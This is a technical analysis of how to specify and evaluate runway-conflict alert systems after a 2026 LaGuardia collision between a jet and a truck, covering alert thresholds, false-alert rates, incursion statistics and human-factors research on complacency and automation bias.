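NTSB labels all its findings preliminary, but its account of the sequence of events is unlikely to change much because it rests on radio recordings, flight data, vehicle tracking and video. FOD News notes that NTSB has not assigned a probable cause and that a final report typically takes about a year. NTSB has not yet explained why the controller gave the crossing clearance, whether the truck's crew saw the red lights, or how far workload contributed. In August the FAA found that two other controllers had left an hour early that night (ABC7, *2 air traffic controllers left early*, 2026) and was seeking to dismiss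 them (ABC News, *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision*, 2026). NTSB had described the two who stayed as the normal number for the shift, and nobody has yet established whether more staff would have changed the outcome.

### Defining the event and the operational domain

The FAA counts a runway incursion only when something is on the runway incorrectly, which makes its definition a poor trigger for an alarm. Truck 1 had permission to cross, so software that treats a cleared vehicle as harmless would have ignored it. Defining the event by position and movement alone is safer. For example, a requirement could cover any vehicle or aircraft that is inside the hold lines, or on course to be there, when a landing aircraft is less than 25 seconds from the point where their paths cross.

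A buyer can also ask the system to detect conflicting clearances, such as permission to land on a runway and permission to cross it in front of the same aircraft. Software can find this conflict without tracking the truck. At LaGuardia, the clearances conflicted from 23:37:04, three seconds before the truck moved. But the software needs the controller's clearances as input. Either controllers enter each one on a screen, which takes time from someone already working two frequencies, or speech recognition transcribes the radio and sometimes makes mistakes.

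The specification should also name what the system will not detect. One likely example is a person on foot, who carries no transponder and gives a weak radar echo.

The next part of the specification is the operational domain, which lists the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Each condition needs to be described specifically enough for a tester to reproduce it. The values in this example are illustrative.

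| Condition | Entry in the specification |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Up to 80 aircraft movements an hour |
| Vehicles | Alone or in groups of up to eight, as little as 10 m apart, moving or stationary |
| Vehicle equipment | With or without a working transponder |
| Light and weather | Day and night; rain up to a stated rate; visibility down to 200 m |
| Sensors | Surface radar working, and no more than one transponder receiver out of service |
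| Area | The runways, and every taxiway to 150 m back from its hold line |

Suppliers and buyers are likely to argue most over vehicle equipment. A supplier would rather promise performance only for vehicles with transponders, which is reasonable if the airport then installs them. In May 2025, ten months before the collision, the FAA advised airports with ASDE-X to put transmitters on emergency vehicles and others that drive near runways. This advice, CertAlert 25-01, was voluntary, according to FOD News. Fortune (2026) reported that LaGuardia's emergency vehicles received transponders after the collision.

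A narrow domain can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a supplier promises to detect 99% of conflicts within a domain that excludes vehicles without transponders, and one conflict in five involves such a vehicle. If the system misses all of those, it catches 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%, of all conflicts. The contract should therefore require both percentages. It should also require the supplier to report how often traffic falls outside the domain, because emergency convoys are rare on an ordinary day but have urgent reasons to cross runways.

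### Coverage, and what silence means

Coverage requirements state where the sensors must find an object, how accurately and how often. Suppliers often express them as an average over the whole airfield, which can hide a blind spot beside a hangar. It is better to set a minimum for each hold line and test it by driving vehicles there. The LaGuardia case is also a reason to specify resolution, the ability to distinguish objects that are close together. A tester could take seven trucks to a hold line at night with their transponders off, have them bunch up and spread out, and count the targets on the display.

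No airport can remove every weakness in its sensors, so the system also has to show where it cannot currently detect a conflict. To the controller at LaGuardia, a display with no alert could have meant either that no vehicle was in danger or that the software could not tell. The red lights have a milder form of this problem, because a driver who sees them unlit cannot tell an empty runway from one where an aircraft will pass within three seconds.

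Most systems already have some kind of fault indication, but a fault indication would not necessarily have appeared here. Such checks typically confirm that the radar is turning and messages are arriving, and NTSB reported no equipment failure. What went wrong was the quality of the result. The requirement should therefore apply to the tracks the software produces as well as to the data it receives:

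*For each runway crossing, the display shall distinguish three states: a predicted conflict, no predicted conflict, and unable to predict. It shall show "unable to predict" within 5 seconds whenever the system detects an object within 150 metres of the runway but cannot maintain a reliable track of it.*

The convoy was waiting near the crossing at least 20 seconds before the controller cleared it to cross. If the echoes were already merging by then, this marker would have been on the screen when the controller gave the clearance. A simple procedure could forbid anyone to cross that runway in front of an arriving aircraft while the marker shows, unless a controller has checked by eye that there is room.

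Mowers, snowploughs and maintenance crews also work in groups and can trigger the marker, and controllers will soon stop noticing it if it shows for half the day. It should be visual, with a sound only when an arriving aircraft is close. The buyer should cap the number of hours per month for which it may appear. If the system exceeds the cap, the remedy is better sensors or more transponders, since a longer delay before the marker appears would only hide the problem. The marker also cannot reveal an object that no sensor has detected, so the absence of a warning still does not prove that a runway is clear.

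### A time budget

A time budget adds up the delays from the first detectable sign of danger to the moment the vehicle stops. This budget is for Truck 1 and assumes that ASDE-X could track it, which it could not. It starts when the truck moves off at 23:37:07, because a system that relies on movement has nothing to detect before then.

| Step | Assumed time | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Software registers that the truck is moving towards the runway | 2 s | 23:37:09 |
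| Software predicts the conflict and sounds the alert | 1 s | 23:37:10 |
| Controller notices, understands and decides | 5 s | 23:37:15 |
| Controller makes the radio call | 3 s | 23:37:18 |
| Driver recognises the order and brakes | 2 s | 23:37:20 |
| Truck stops from 47 km/h, slowing by 3 m/s each second | 4.3 s | 23:37:24 |

All the durations are assumptions, and the braking rate is a guess for a heavy vehicle on wet pavement. A buyer should replace them all with measurements. Two seconds for the software is optimistic, since the truck covered only about 15 metres in its first four seconds. Five seconds for the controller is realistic only if he or she is not in the middle of another call. The radio call needs a free frequency, and two seconds for the driver is realistic only if the driver knows at once who is to stop.

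Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. At 47 km/h, or 13 metres a second, and a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, that is 13² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 28 metres. At 23:37:20 the truck was just over 30 metres from the runway, so on these assumptions it would have stopped two or three metres short. One extra second at any step would have put it about ten metres onto the runway.

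The controller told the truck to stop shortly after 23:37:12, without any alert, whereas the time budget has that call beginning only at 23:37:15. If the alert depended on the truck's movement, transponders and a perfect track might therefore have gained little or no time. If an alert for conflicting clearances had sounded at 23:37:05, the driver would, under the same assumptions, have started braking at 23:37:15, short of the hold line. The missing alert still matters, because an alarm might have removed doubt or drawn in the second controller. But it is too early to say that the alert would have prevented the collision.

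The driver's step departed furthest from the budget. Roughly ten seconds passed between the first order and the collision, and the truck kept accelerating for most of that time. An alert that displays the vehicle's call sign, which a transponder can supply but radar cannot, would help the controller begin with the right name. A warning sent straight to the cab would save more time by removing the controller's five seconds and the radio call's three. The driver would then brake at 23:37:12, when the truck was still moving slowly. Controllers would need the same warning at the same moment, or they could give the driver a contradictory instruction.

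If the controller had instead told the jet to go around, with the same alert and reaction times, the call would have ended at 23:37:18, a second after the main wheels touched down.

The model clause therefore needs two timing rules. If a conflict exists 40 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway, the alert must sound by then. If the conflict arises later, the alert must sound within one second of a conflicting clearance, or within three seconds of the movement that creates the danger. The buyer also has to accept in writing that some conflicts will arise too late for any warning to the tower to prevent them. Those need a different defence, such as the lights, a cab warning or a rule against crossing in front of an aircraft within a stated distance.

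### Setting the alert threshold

A truck driving towards a hold line at 39 km/h illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alerts. A driver who means to stop can brake gently over the last 30 metres, so until then the truck moves the same way whether or not the driver will stop. An alert 60 metres before the line will catch a driver who has misunderstood a clearance, but it will also sound for many drivers who are about to stop. If the system alerts only when the truck crosses the line, nearly every alert will be real, but at LaGuardia that would have left about seven seconds.

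The system warns when the evidence reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold can reduce missed detections but increase false alerts, whereas better sensors or knowledge of the clearances can reduce both. Suppliers should report results at several thresholds, because a single detection percentage is easy to improve by allowing more false alerts.

If a buyer can estimate the loss from a missed conflict, *M*, and from a false alert, *F*, the system should alert when the probability of a real conflict exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If *M* is a thousand times *F*, that threshold is about 0.1%, and most alerts will be false even when the system works as intended. But *F* is not always small, because a false alert can make an airliner abort its landing and climb into other traffic. The rule also treats each alert separately, although a long run of false ones may change how controllers respond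 to the next.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how rare conflicts are. Let *p* be the number of true conflicts per aircraft movement, *d* the share the system detects, and *f* the number of false alerts per movement. Then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + *f*)

Suppose a true conflict occurs once per 100,000 movements, and the system detects 99% of true conflicts but also gives one false alert per 10,000 movements. Over a million movements, it will on average detect 9.9 of the 10 true conflicts and give 100 false alerts, so only about 9% of its alerts will be real.

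Even with perfect detection, only 10 of 110 alerts, or about 9%, would be real. To make half the alerts real, the supplier has to cut false alerts tenfold, to about one per 100,000 movements. A brochure could truthfully describe the original system as free of false alerts on 99.99% of movements, even though most of its alerts are false.

Whether it is tolerable for only 9% of alerts to be real also depends on how often the alarm sounds. An airport with 1,000 movements a day would have a false alert every ten days and a real one about every hundred. A controller on duty for a fifth of that traffic would hear a false alert roughly every seven weeks and a real one every sixteen or seventeen months. False alerts this infrequent are hardly a nuisance, but the controller could still hear ten alarms in a row without a real one among them. A specification should therefore state both the share of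 alerts that are real and the number of false alerts per month.

The tolerable miss rate needs the same translation. At this airport, missing 1% of conflicts means one miss about every 27 years, provided traffic stays within the domain. Proving a miss rate this low takes a very large number of test cases (see "Assuring the machine-learning component").

### How often real conflicts occur

One conflict per 100,000 movements is a convenient figure that can be checked against official statistics. The FAA sorts incursions into four categories: A, in which a collision was narrowly avoided; B, in which there was a significant potential for collision; C, in which there was ample time or distance to avoid a collision; and D, in which there was no immediate safety consequence. Categories A and B count as serious.

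Published totals of runway incursions for 2024 differ, mainly, it appears, because they cover different years. Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* gives nine serious incursions for fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. Broderick's *U.S. Runway Safety Improved In 2024, FAA Data Shows* gives seven, which appears to be for the calendar year. The totals for incursions of all kinds follow the same pattern. AIN (2025) gives 1,758 for 2024, which Ryan identifies as the fiscal-year figure. NBAA's *Bizav Safety Experts Share Tips on Preventing Runway Incursions* (2025) gives 1,667, and Megaproject, which reposted Broderick's article, gives 1,661.

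Later reclassification may account for some of the remaining difference. Broderick warned that investigators can take weeks to classify an event, and FAA's *Runway Safety Statistics* (2025) describes the data as "subject to revision at any given time". The best reading is nine serious incursions for fiscal 2024 and a provisional seven for calendar 2024, and the difference between them should not be read as a trend.

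Percentages also swing widely when totals are small. The FAA reported a 44% rise in serious incursions in 2025, which Ryan calculates as an increase from nine to 13. The FAA's notice did not specify whether 2025 meant the calendar or fiscal year. An increase of four could easily be chance. The earlier fall from 22 in 2023 to seven in 2024 is harder to explain that way.

NBAA counts 56.6 million take-offs and landings in 2024. It reports 1,667 incursions, or about one per 34,000 movements, and nine serious incursions, or about one per 6.3 million. The next table applies the earlier formula to these rates, with the detection rate still at 99%.

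| What counts as a true conflict | Rate | Real share of alerts, with one false alert per 10,000 movements | False alerts allowed if half are to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incursion | 1 per 34,000 movements | 23% | 1 per 34,000 movements |
| The worked example | 1 per 100,000 | 9% | 1 per 101,000 |
| Serious incursions only | 1 per 6.3 million | 0.16% | 1 per 6.4 million |

Counting only serious incursions as real alerts is too strict, because a controller also wants to know about a truck that crosses the hold line while the next arrival is still a minute away, even if the event is later classed as Category C. Under that definition, about one alert in 640 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the airport with 1,000 movements a day could have only one false alert every 17 years, which no supplier can promise for a system that warns early. Counting every incursion is too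 broad, because a Category D event may need no warning. The worked example uses a definition between these two, which is a reasonable starting point but still an assumption.

Incursion counts also leave out some events the system should catch. If a controller stops a truck just before the hold line, no incursion is recorded, although an alert a few seconds earlier would have been correct. A buyer can get a better estimate by replaying several months of its own surveillance recordings and having controllers judge each close approach. These recordings have the same blind spots as the live system, so reviewers need video and radio recordings too.

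An airport's own record of serious incursions contains far too few events for this purpose. Maui Now reported that, in an analysis of FAA data for 2021 to 2024, no airport had more than three high-risk incursions and LaGuardia had none. National data are less useful than they could be, because the FAA mostly analyses incursions airport by airport and has no integrated approach across the agency, according to the transport department's inspector general, as reported in AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations*.

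The statistics are more useful for choosing test cases. For 2023, FAA's *Ending Serious Close Calls* attributes 60% of incursions to pilot deviations, 20% to operational incidents (typically controller errors) and 20% to vehicles and pedestrians. A supplier that tests its system only on trucks entering a runway without permission would leave out most kinds of incursion, including those in which a controller wrongly clears a truck to enter.

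### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond slowly to an alarm, or not at all, because it has often been wrong. If the effect is strong, lowering the alarm threshold can mean that the system detects more conflicts but controllers act on fewer of them.

The best field evidence comes from en-route control, where controllers keep aircraft apart between airports and a conflict alert warns them that two aircraft may pass too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, it assessed whether the alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft changed its path in response, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. It found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities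 with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains the others, because a controller who has already spotted the conflict does not depend on the alarm, so its past errors matter less. The finding also limits how far the study applies to towers, since en-route controllers usually have longer to see a conflict developing than a tower controller has when a truck starts moving. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a modest effect, and radar tracks cannot show what a controller thought of an alarm.

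Laboratory results differ. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less and did better at the tracking task. They seem to have shifted their attention from the unreliable alarm to the tracking task, which is sensible except when an alert is true. Alerts that missed conflicts also caused problems, so a stricter threshold was not a simple solution. The students had less experience than controllers, and a second task competed for their attention. That second task makes the experiment more relevant to a night like the one at LaGuardia, when one person worked two frequencies.

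Other field studies show how common unhelpful alerts are, though they cannot show whether such alerts cause people to ignore useful ones. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of alerts and the frequency and timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of en-route conflict alerts, 44% of conflict alerts around airports and 91% of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisances. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an earlier study of real alerts at en-route, approach and tower facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most of them and that many were very brief.

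A controller's failure to respond to an alert is weak evidence of the cry-wolf effect, because the controller may have already solved the problem or the alert may have ended before anyone could act. For the same reason, a specification should separate false alerts, where there was no danger, from nuisance alerts, which are correct under the rules but of no use to the controller. Better tracking reduces false alerts, but reducing nuisance alerts requires different rules, such as a short delay before the alarm sounds when there is time to spare.

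Controllers may well stop tolerating false alerts when nearly all alerts are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 11 months in West African upper airspace, where 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts were false, so a controller who ignored them all would almost always have been right. The study warns that controllers may come to disregard such alerts, especially when other alarms make the same sound.

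The evidence does not support a universal limit on false alerts. Experienced controllers coped when about half were false, but they could usually see the conflict for themselves. A runway alert matters most when they cannot, in fog, at night or during an emergency elsewhere on the airfield. A buyer should therefore set a provisional limit on the false-alert rate, then use a simulator to measure how controllers busy on two frequencies respond to true alerts at that rate and at several times that rate. If responses slow down as false alerts increase, the limit is too loose. If a system rarely gives a false alert, controllers may instead stop checking for themselves, a risk discussed in "What reliable automation does to an operator's attention".

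## What reliable automation does to an operator's attention

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments with students, pilots and working controllers to test how well people monitor reliable automation. Most of these experiments found that people miss some failures of a machine they have learned to trust. The size of the effect varies widely, and researchers still dispute whether checking a dependable machine less often is careless or sensible.

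### How complacency and automation bias are related

A researcher can measure complacency while the automation is working properly, for instance by recording how often a controller looks at the runway. Automation bias appears only when the machine is wrong, either as an omission error, where the operator doesn't act because there was no warning, or as a commission error, where the operator acts on bad advice. With a tool that only sounds an alarm, the main risk is omission errors, while one that also proposes a go-around can cause both.

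Failing to check an automated system and accepting its errors can occur separately. A tower controller may stop checking the runway for years without harm because the alert happens to miss nothing in that time. Another may look at the surveillance display before every clearance and still accept a wrong message on it.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and bias largely to where people direct their attention. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops through which these problems could develop. Each correct result raises the operator's trust a little, and the operator puts less effort into the next check. When the aid is right again, the reduced effort does no harm, which encourages the operator to check even less. A failure lowers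 trust and makes the operator check again. Better automation fails less often, so the operator goes longer without that correction.

Other work also competes for attention. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, list workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the reliability and consistency of the automation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses a model with four influences on where an operator looks:

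- salience, or how much something stands out
- effort, or how far the eyes have to travel to reach it
- expectancy, or how likely something is to happen there
- value, or how much the task there matters

The model adds salience, expectancy and value, and subtracts effort. A tower controller with a dependable alert hardly expects to find a conflict by looking out of the window, and turning to it takes effort. The runway matters as much as ever, but according to Wickens, people rarely look at displays that seldom change and lie off to one side, even when they value them.

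### Constant reliability and competing tasks

If complacency comes from divided attention, it should weaken when the operator has nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that it did in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which reported the first experiments to measure complacency's effect on performance. Forty people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

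After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability can make people relax even when a machine performs badly. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

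A runway alert resembles the constant condition because it behaves in much the same way day after day, and a tower controller always has other work. But participants met repeated failures within two hours, whereas a good runway system might miss one conflict in decades, so nobody can estimate from this experiment how much a controller still checks after a year without a failure. The experiment does give buyers a reason to distrust demonstrations in which controllers have nothing to do except look for missed conflicts. The controllers will probably find those conflicts, and the buyer will learn little about an ordinary shift.

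### Controllers who only watch

Some plans for air traffic management would have pilots or software keep aircraft apart, with the controller stepping in when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this management by exception. They taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the proposed system, then explored it with them.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) measured the possible drawbacks of this change. In a simulator, certified controllers either controlled the traffic, finding conflicts and instructing aircraft to resolve them, or only watched and clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. The moderate-traffic scenario averaged 11 aircraft and the heavy one 17. The detailed results come from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an unsigned set of notes on the experiment. They should be treated with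 some caution because there were 14 controllers according to the notes but 18 according to the paper's abstract.

According to these notes, controllers flagged conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when they were controlling traffic and 197 seconds ahead when they were only watching it. Watching delayed them only in heavy traffic, by almost two minutes. Controllers missed 65% of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between controlling and watching. Their workload was also about the same in both roles. They seemed to remember less of the traffic after watching, recalling 6% of aircraft altitudes compared with 17% after controlling, but this difference was only marginally significant.

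The monitoring condition imitated a system in which pilots, not automation, keep aircraft apart, so trust in automation cannot explain the delay. The delay seems to come from having no decisions to make. Even a much shorter delay would be too long in a control tower.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated airspace where pilots shared the decisions. An automated aid that detected conflicts improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload as long as it was reliable. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

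Wickens describes a similar result with an aid that proposes solutions. The 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience, worked through several blocks of traffic in which the aid was always right. Then it advised a manoeuvre that solved one conflict but sent the aircraft towards another. Participants prevented fewer losses of separation on this first failure than when the aid was correct. Half of them also had a display of the aircraft's heights, and their performance fell much less.

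Part of the explanation is that automation changes where operators look. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, recorded the eye movements of 16 certified US controllers in simulations with three levels of automation. The most basic level used paper flight strips, and the most advanced predicted conflicts and let controllers try out a new route before issuing it. En-route controllers often work in pairs, with a radar controller directing the aircraft and a data controller planning ahead and helping. As automation increased, the data controller looked less at the radar and more at the decision-support tool. When traffic was heavier, the data controller looked at the radar more.

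Overall, more automation also lowered the controllers' awareness of the traffic, though the measures did not all agree. But where expert observers saw any difference in performance, they rated the controllers better with more automation. So an operator who looks less at the raw picture can still do the job well as long as the tool is right.

### When the aid gives a wrong answer

Commission errors are easier to study in a task where the aid gives explicit advice. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Students also had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to a prompt that appeared at random. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer recorded which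 readings each student checked.

Three groups of 14 had an automated aid, and a fourth group worked without one. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the 19th.

| What the aid did | What the student still did | Average time to the correct repair order | Students who got the nineteenth fault wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | Planned and carried out the response | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
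| Gave a diagnosis and listed the actions needed | Carried out the actions | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and, once the student approved, did everything | Approved or refused | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |
| No aid | Everything | Longer | 1 of 14 |

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. During training, the researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

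The type of aid made no significant difference to the number of errors, but with 14 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which the type of aid did matter. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots advice about ice on the aircraft. When the advice was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a military command task.

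The type of aid did affect how carefully students checked. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, but students who only had to approve the response were more than seven seconds faster, and they spent less time verifying the diagnosis than students who had to plan the response themselves. With the most complicated faults, they also tended to skip the test actions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. Their aid worked much like the version of the runway tool that transmits a go-around when the controller presses a key. A controller using that version might well act sooner than one who still has to plan and speak the instruction.

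An aid that acts by itself unless the operator vetoes it may instead increase checking. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using nearly the same life-support task, found that people with such an aid spent more time cross-checking. They had a fixed interval in which to object and could not shorten it by agreeing. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had a strong effect, so a buyer should not assume that a veto period makes controllers more careful.

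The aids improved accuracy on average. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly, while those with one averaged about 98% over 19 faults. Students with an aid got nearly all of the first 18 right, and 57% of them got the nineteenth right, when the aid's advice was wrong. If people followed wrong advice 43% of the time however often the aid gave it, the aid could be wrong about roughly one fault in five before they would do better alone. But this calculation gives every error the same weight. A runway system that rarely fails, but does so when an unlit truck is on the runway at night, can raise average accuracy and still contribute to a collision that an unaided controller would have prevented.

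Manzey and colleagues also used the click records to see how the 18 errors came about. Only seven of these students had skipped a reading they needed; the other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, apparently because something looked wrong. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent the usual time on each reading, and the researchers suspected that they had looked at the readings without taking them in.

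A second experiment tested this with 88 other students, all of whom used the aid that needed only their approval. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had responded to a final wrong diagnosis from the aid, and the student then had to report the readings. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was actually much lower. One student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

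These numbers are small, but they are relevant to the common claim in safety cases that a controller verifies each output. A log showing that the controller glanced at the radar is weak evidence that they took in what it displayed.

### Experience, warnings and a second person

Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. All 88 had heard the verbal warning, so experiencing a failure seems to protect people in a way that a warning does not. The early failure also led students to check more thoroughly. Throughout the session, they opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% among the others. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking even as it recovered.

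The results do not support the expectation that bias simply grows with each correct answer. Among students who had seen no failure, 6 of 22 made the error after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, and the sessions lasted hours, while habits at work form over months or years.

Error rates also vary widely between experiments. In two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other, so a safety calculation for a control tower should not use figures from this research. Buyers can rely on the direction of the effect, but they must measure its size with their own staff.

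The results with pilots and qualified controllers suggest that expertise offers limited protection against complacency and automation bias. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as beginners. They judged that simple practice does not remove complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias, which they also found in teams.

Colleagues who read the same display do not judge it independently, which may explain the finding about teams. If two controllers each had a 43% chance of accepting a wrong message and judged it independently, both would accept it only about 18% of the time. But if one accepts the message because such messages usually turn out to be right, the other has the same reason to accept it. The eye movements that Willems and Heiney recorded show a further problem, which is that the tool drew away the attention of the person who was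 supposed to help with the radar.

A second person adds most by using a different source of information, such as the view from the window. The two colleagues who back up the tower controller in the model clause have no such source. If the system misses the conflict, there is no alert to pass on to them, and all three people know only that no alert has come.

### Whether "complacency" is a fair word

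Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that a missed failure is weak evidence that the operator was complacent. Even someone who divides attention optimally will sometimes be looking at another display when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would have checked, and then show that this operator checked less often. An experiment that counts missed failures without recording the checks cannot show this.

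Dekker and Hollnagel, in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), thought the concept of complacency was faulty. An investigator says that an operator missed a failure out of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure. That explanation cannot be disproved, and it gives a designer nothing to change. It also makes the operator responsible for a weakness that may lie in the equipment or the workload.

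Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which their critics had attacked on similar grounds. They argued that researchers can measure each of these through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, separately from how well the person performs the task. Theories that use these measures make predictions that experiments can contradict.

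The life-support experiments help to settle part of the dispute because Manzey and colleagues did what Moray and Inagaki had asked. They worked out in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis, and counted how many of these the student opened while the aid was still right. Students opened 93.5% on average, and this stayed stable over the session. They did gradually stop opening other readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. They saved effort where it did least harm, roughly as the sampling objection implies. They also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93% when they needed three or four, and 91% when they also had to intervene in the system.

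*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* further supports the idea of complacency. It calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and compares this with data from earlier experiments. At least some of the time, people whose automation was consistently and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than they could have.

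The critics are right that in accident investigations, the word "complacency" often adds nothing to the fact that somebody missed something. But in an experiment that records checking separately from misses, complacency is a measured shortfall in checking, and a researcher can find no shortfall. Neither side's argument accounts well for the students who checked as often as anyone could ask, opening every reading, but took none of them in.

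### How often an operator should check

A simple calculation shows how far a rational operator would reduce checks as automation improves. Suppose tower staff compare the surveillance display with an independent source, such as a vehicle parked at a known position, every *T* hours. Each check costs *c*. The system fails *r* times an hour on average, and each hour a failure goes unnoticed costs *d*.

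The checks cost *c* ÷ *T* per hour. A failure can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts *T* ÷ 2 hours before somebody finds it. Failures therefore cost *rd* × *T* ÷ 2 per hour, and the total is

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent checks do the same to the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

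*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*))

The table applies this with invented values. Each check counts as a loss of one unit, and an unnoticed failure as a loss of 800 units an hour unless the table gives another value.

| Failures | Best interval between checks | Average time before someone notices a failure | Damage per failure | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 200 | 4 |
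| One per 10,000 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| One per 10,000 hours, each 100 times as costly per hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 20,000 | 4 |

If the system fails 100 times less often, staff should check it one tenth as often. Each failure then goes unnoticed for ten times as long and does ten times as much damage, but total damage and time spent checking both fall by nine tenths. An investigator of such a failure will find that nobody had checked the system for hours, even though staff were following the best possible schedule.

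If failures become 100 times rarer but each does 100 times as much damage, the best interval between checks stays the same. Operators learn from experience how often a system fails, but most will never see its worst failure, so they will probably adjust to the failure rate and check too seldom. The organisation that runs the system should set the interval because it knows more about the possible damage.

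*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In the formula here, by contrast, a lower failure rate lengthens the interval between checks unless the damage rises to match. Two models can give different results because they count different costs, which is a reason to write down the costs before judging whether an operator checks too little.

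The formula also assumes that every check finds any failure present. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding it, a failure lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval then shrinks by about 42%, from 30 minutes to about 17 in the first example. Operators who miss failures when they check should therefore check more often, although a check that is harder to do absent-mindedly would be better.

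The failure rate of a machine-learning component can also change sharply with conditions. In the life-support experiments, the researchers chose when the aids failed, and students could not tell when a failure was more likely. If a camera system fails 100 times more often in fog than in clear daylight, staff should check it ten times as often in fog. A controller who has mostly seen it work in daylight may trust it too much on the first foggy morning.

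On a runway, the damage does not build up hour by hour. A conflict that the system misses either ends in a collision within seconds or passes. Suppose that a controller has 25 seconds in which looking at the runway would still help. If the controller looks at least every 25 seconds, every such conflict comes to notice in time, provided that looking also means seeing. If the controller looks every five minutes, the chance falls to 25 ÷ 300, or about 8%. With *τ* for the time available and *M* for the loss from a missed conflict, and with *r* now counting only the conflicts that the system misses, the cost for any interval longer than *τ* is

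cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rM*(1 − *τ*/*T*)

As *T* grows, this either rises or falls throughout, depending on whether *rMτ* is larger or smaller than *c*. The best choice is therefore to check every *τ* or not at all. Occasional glances take up attention and catch very little.

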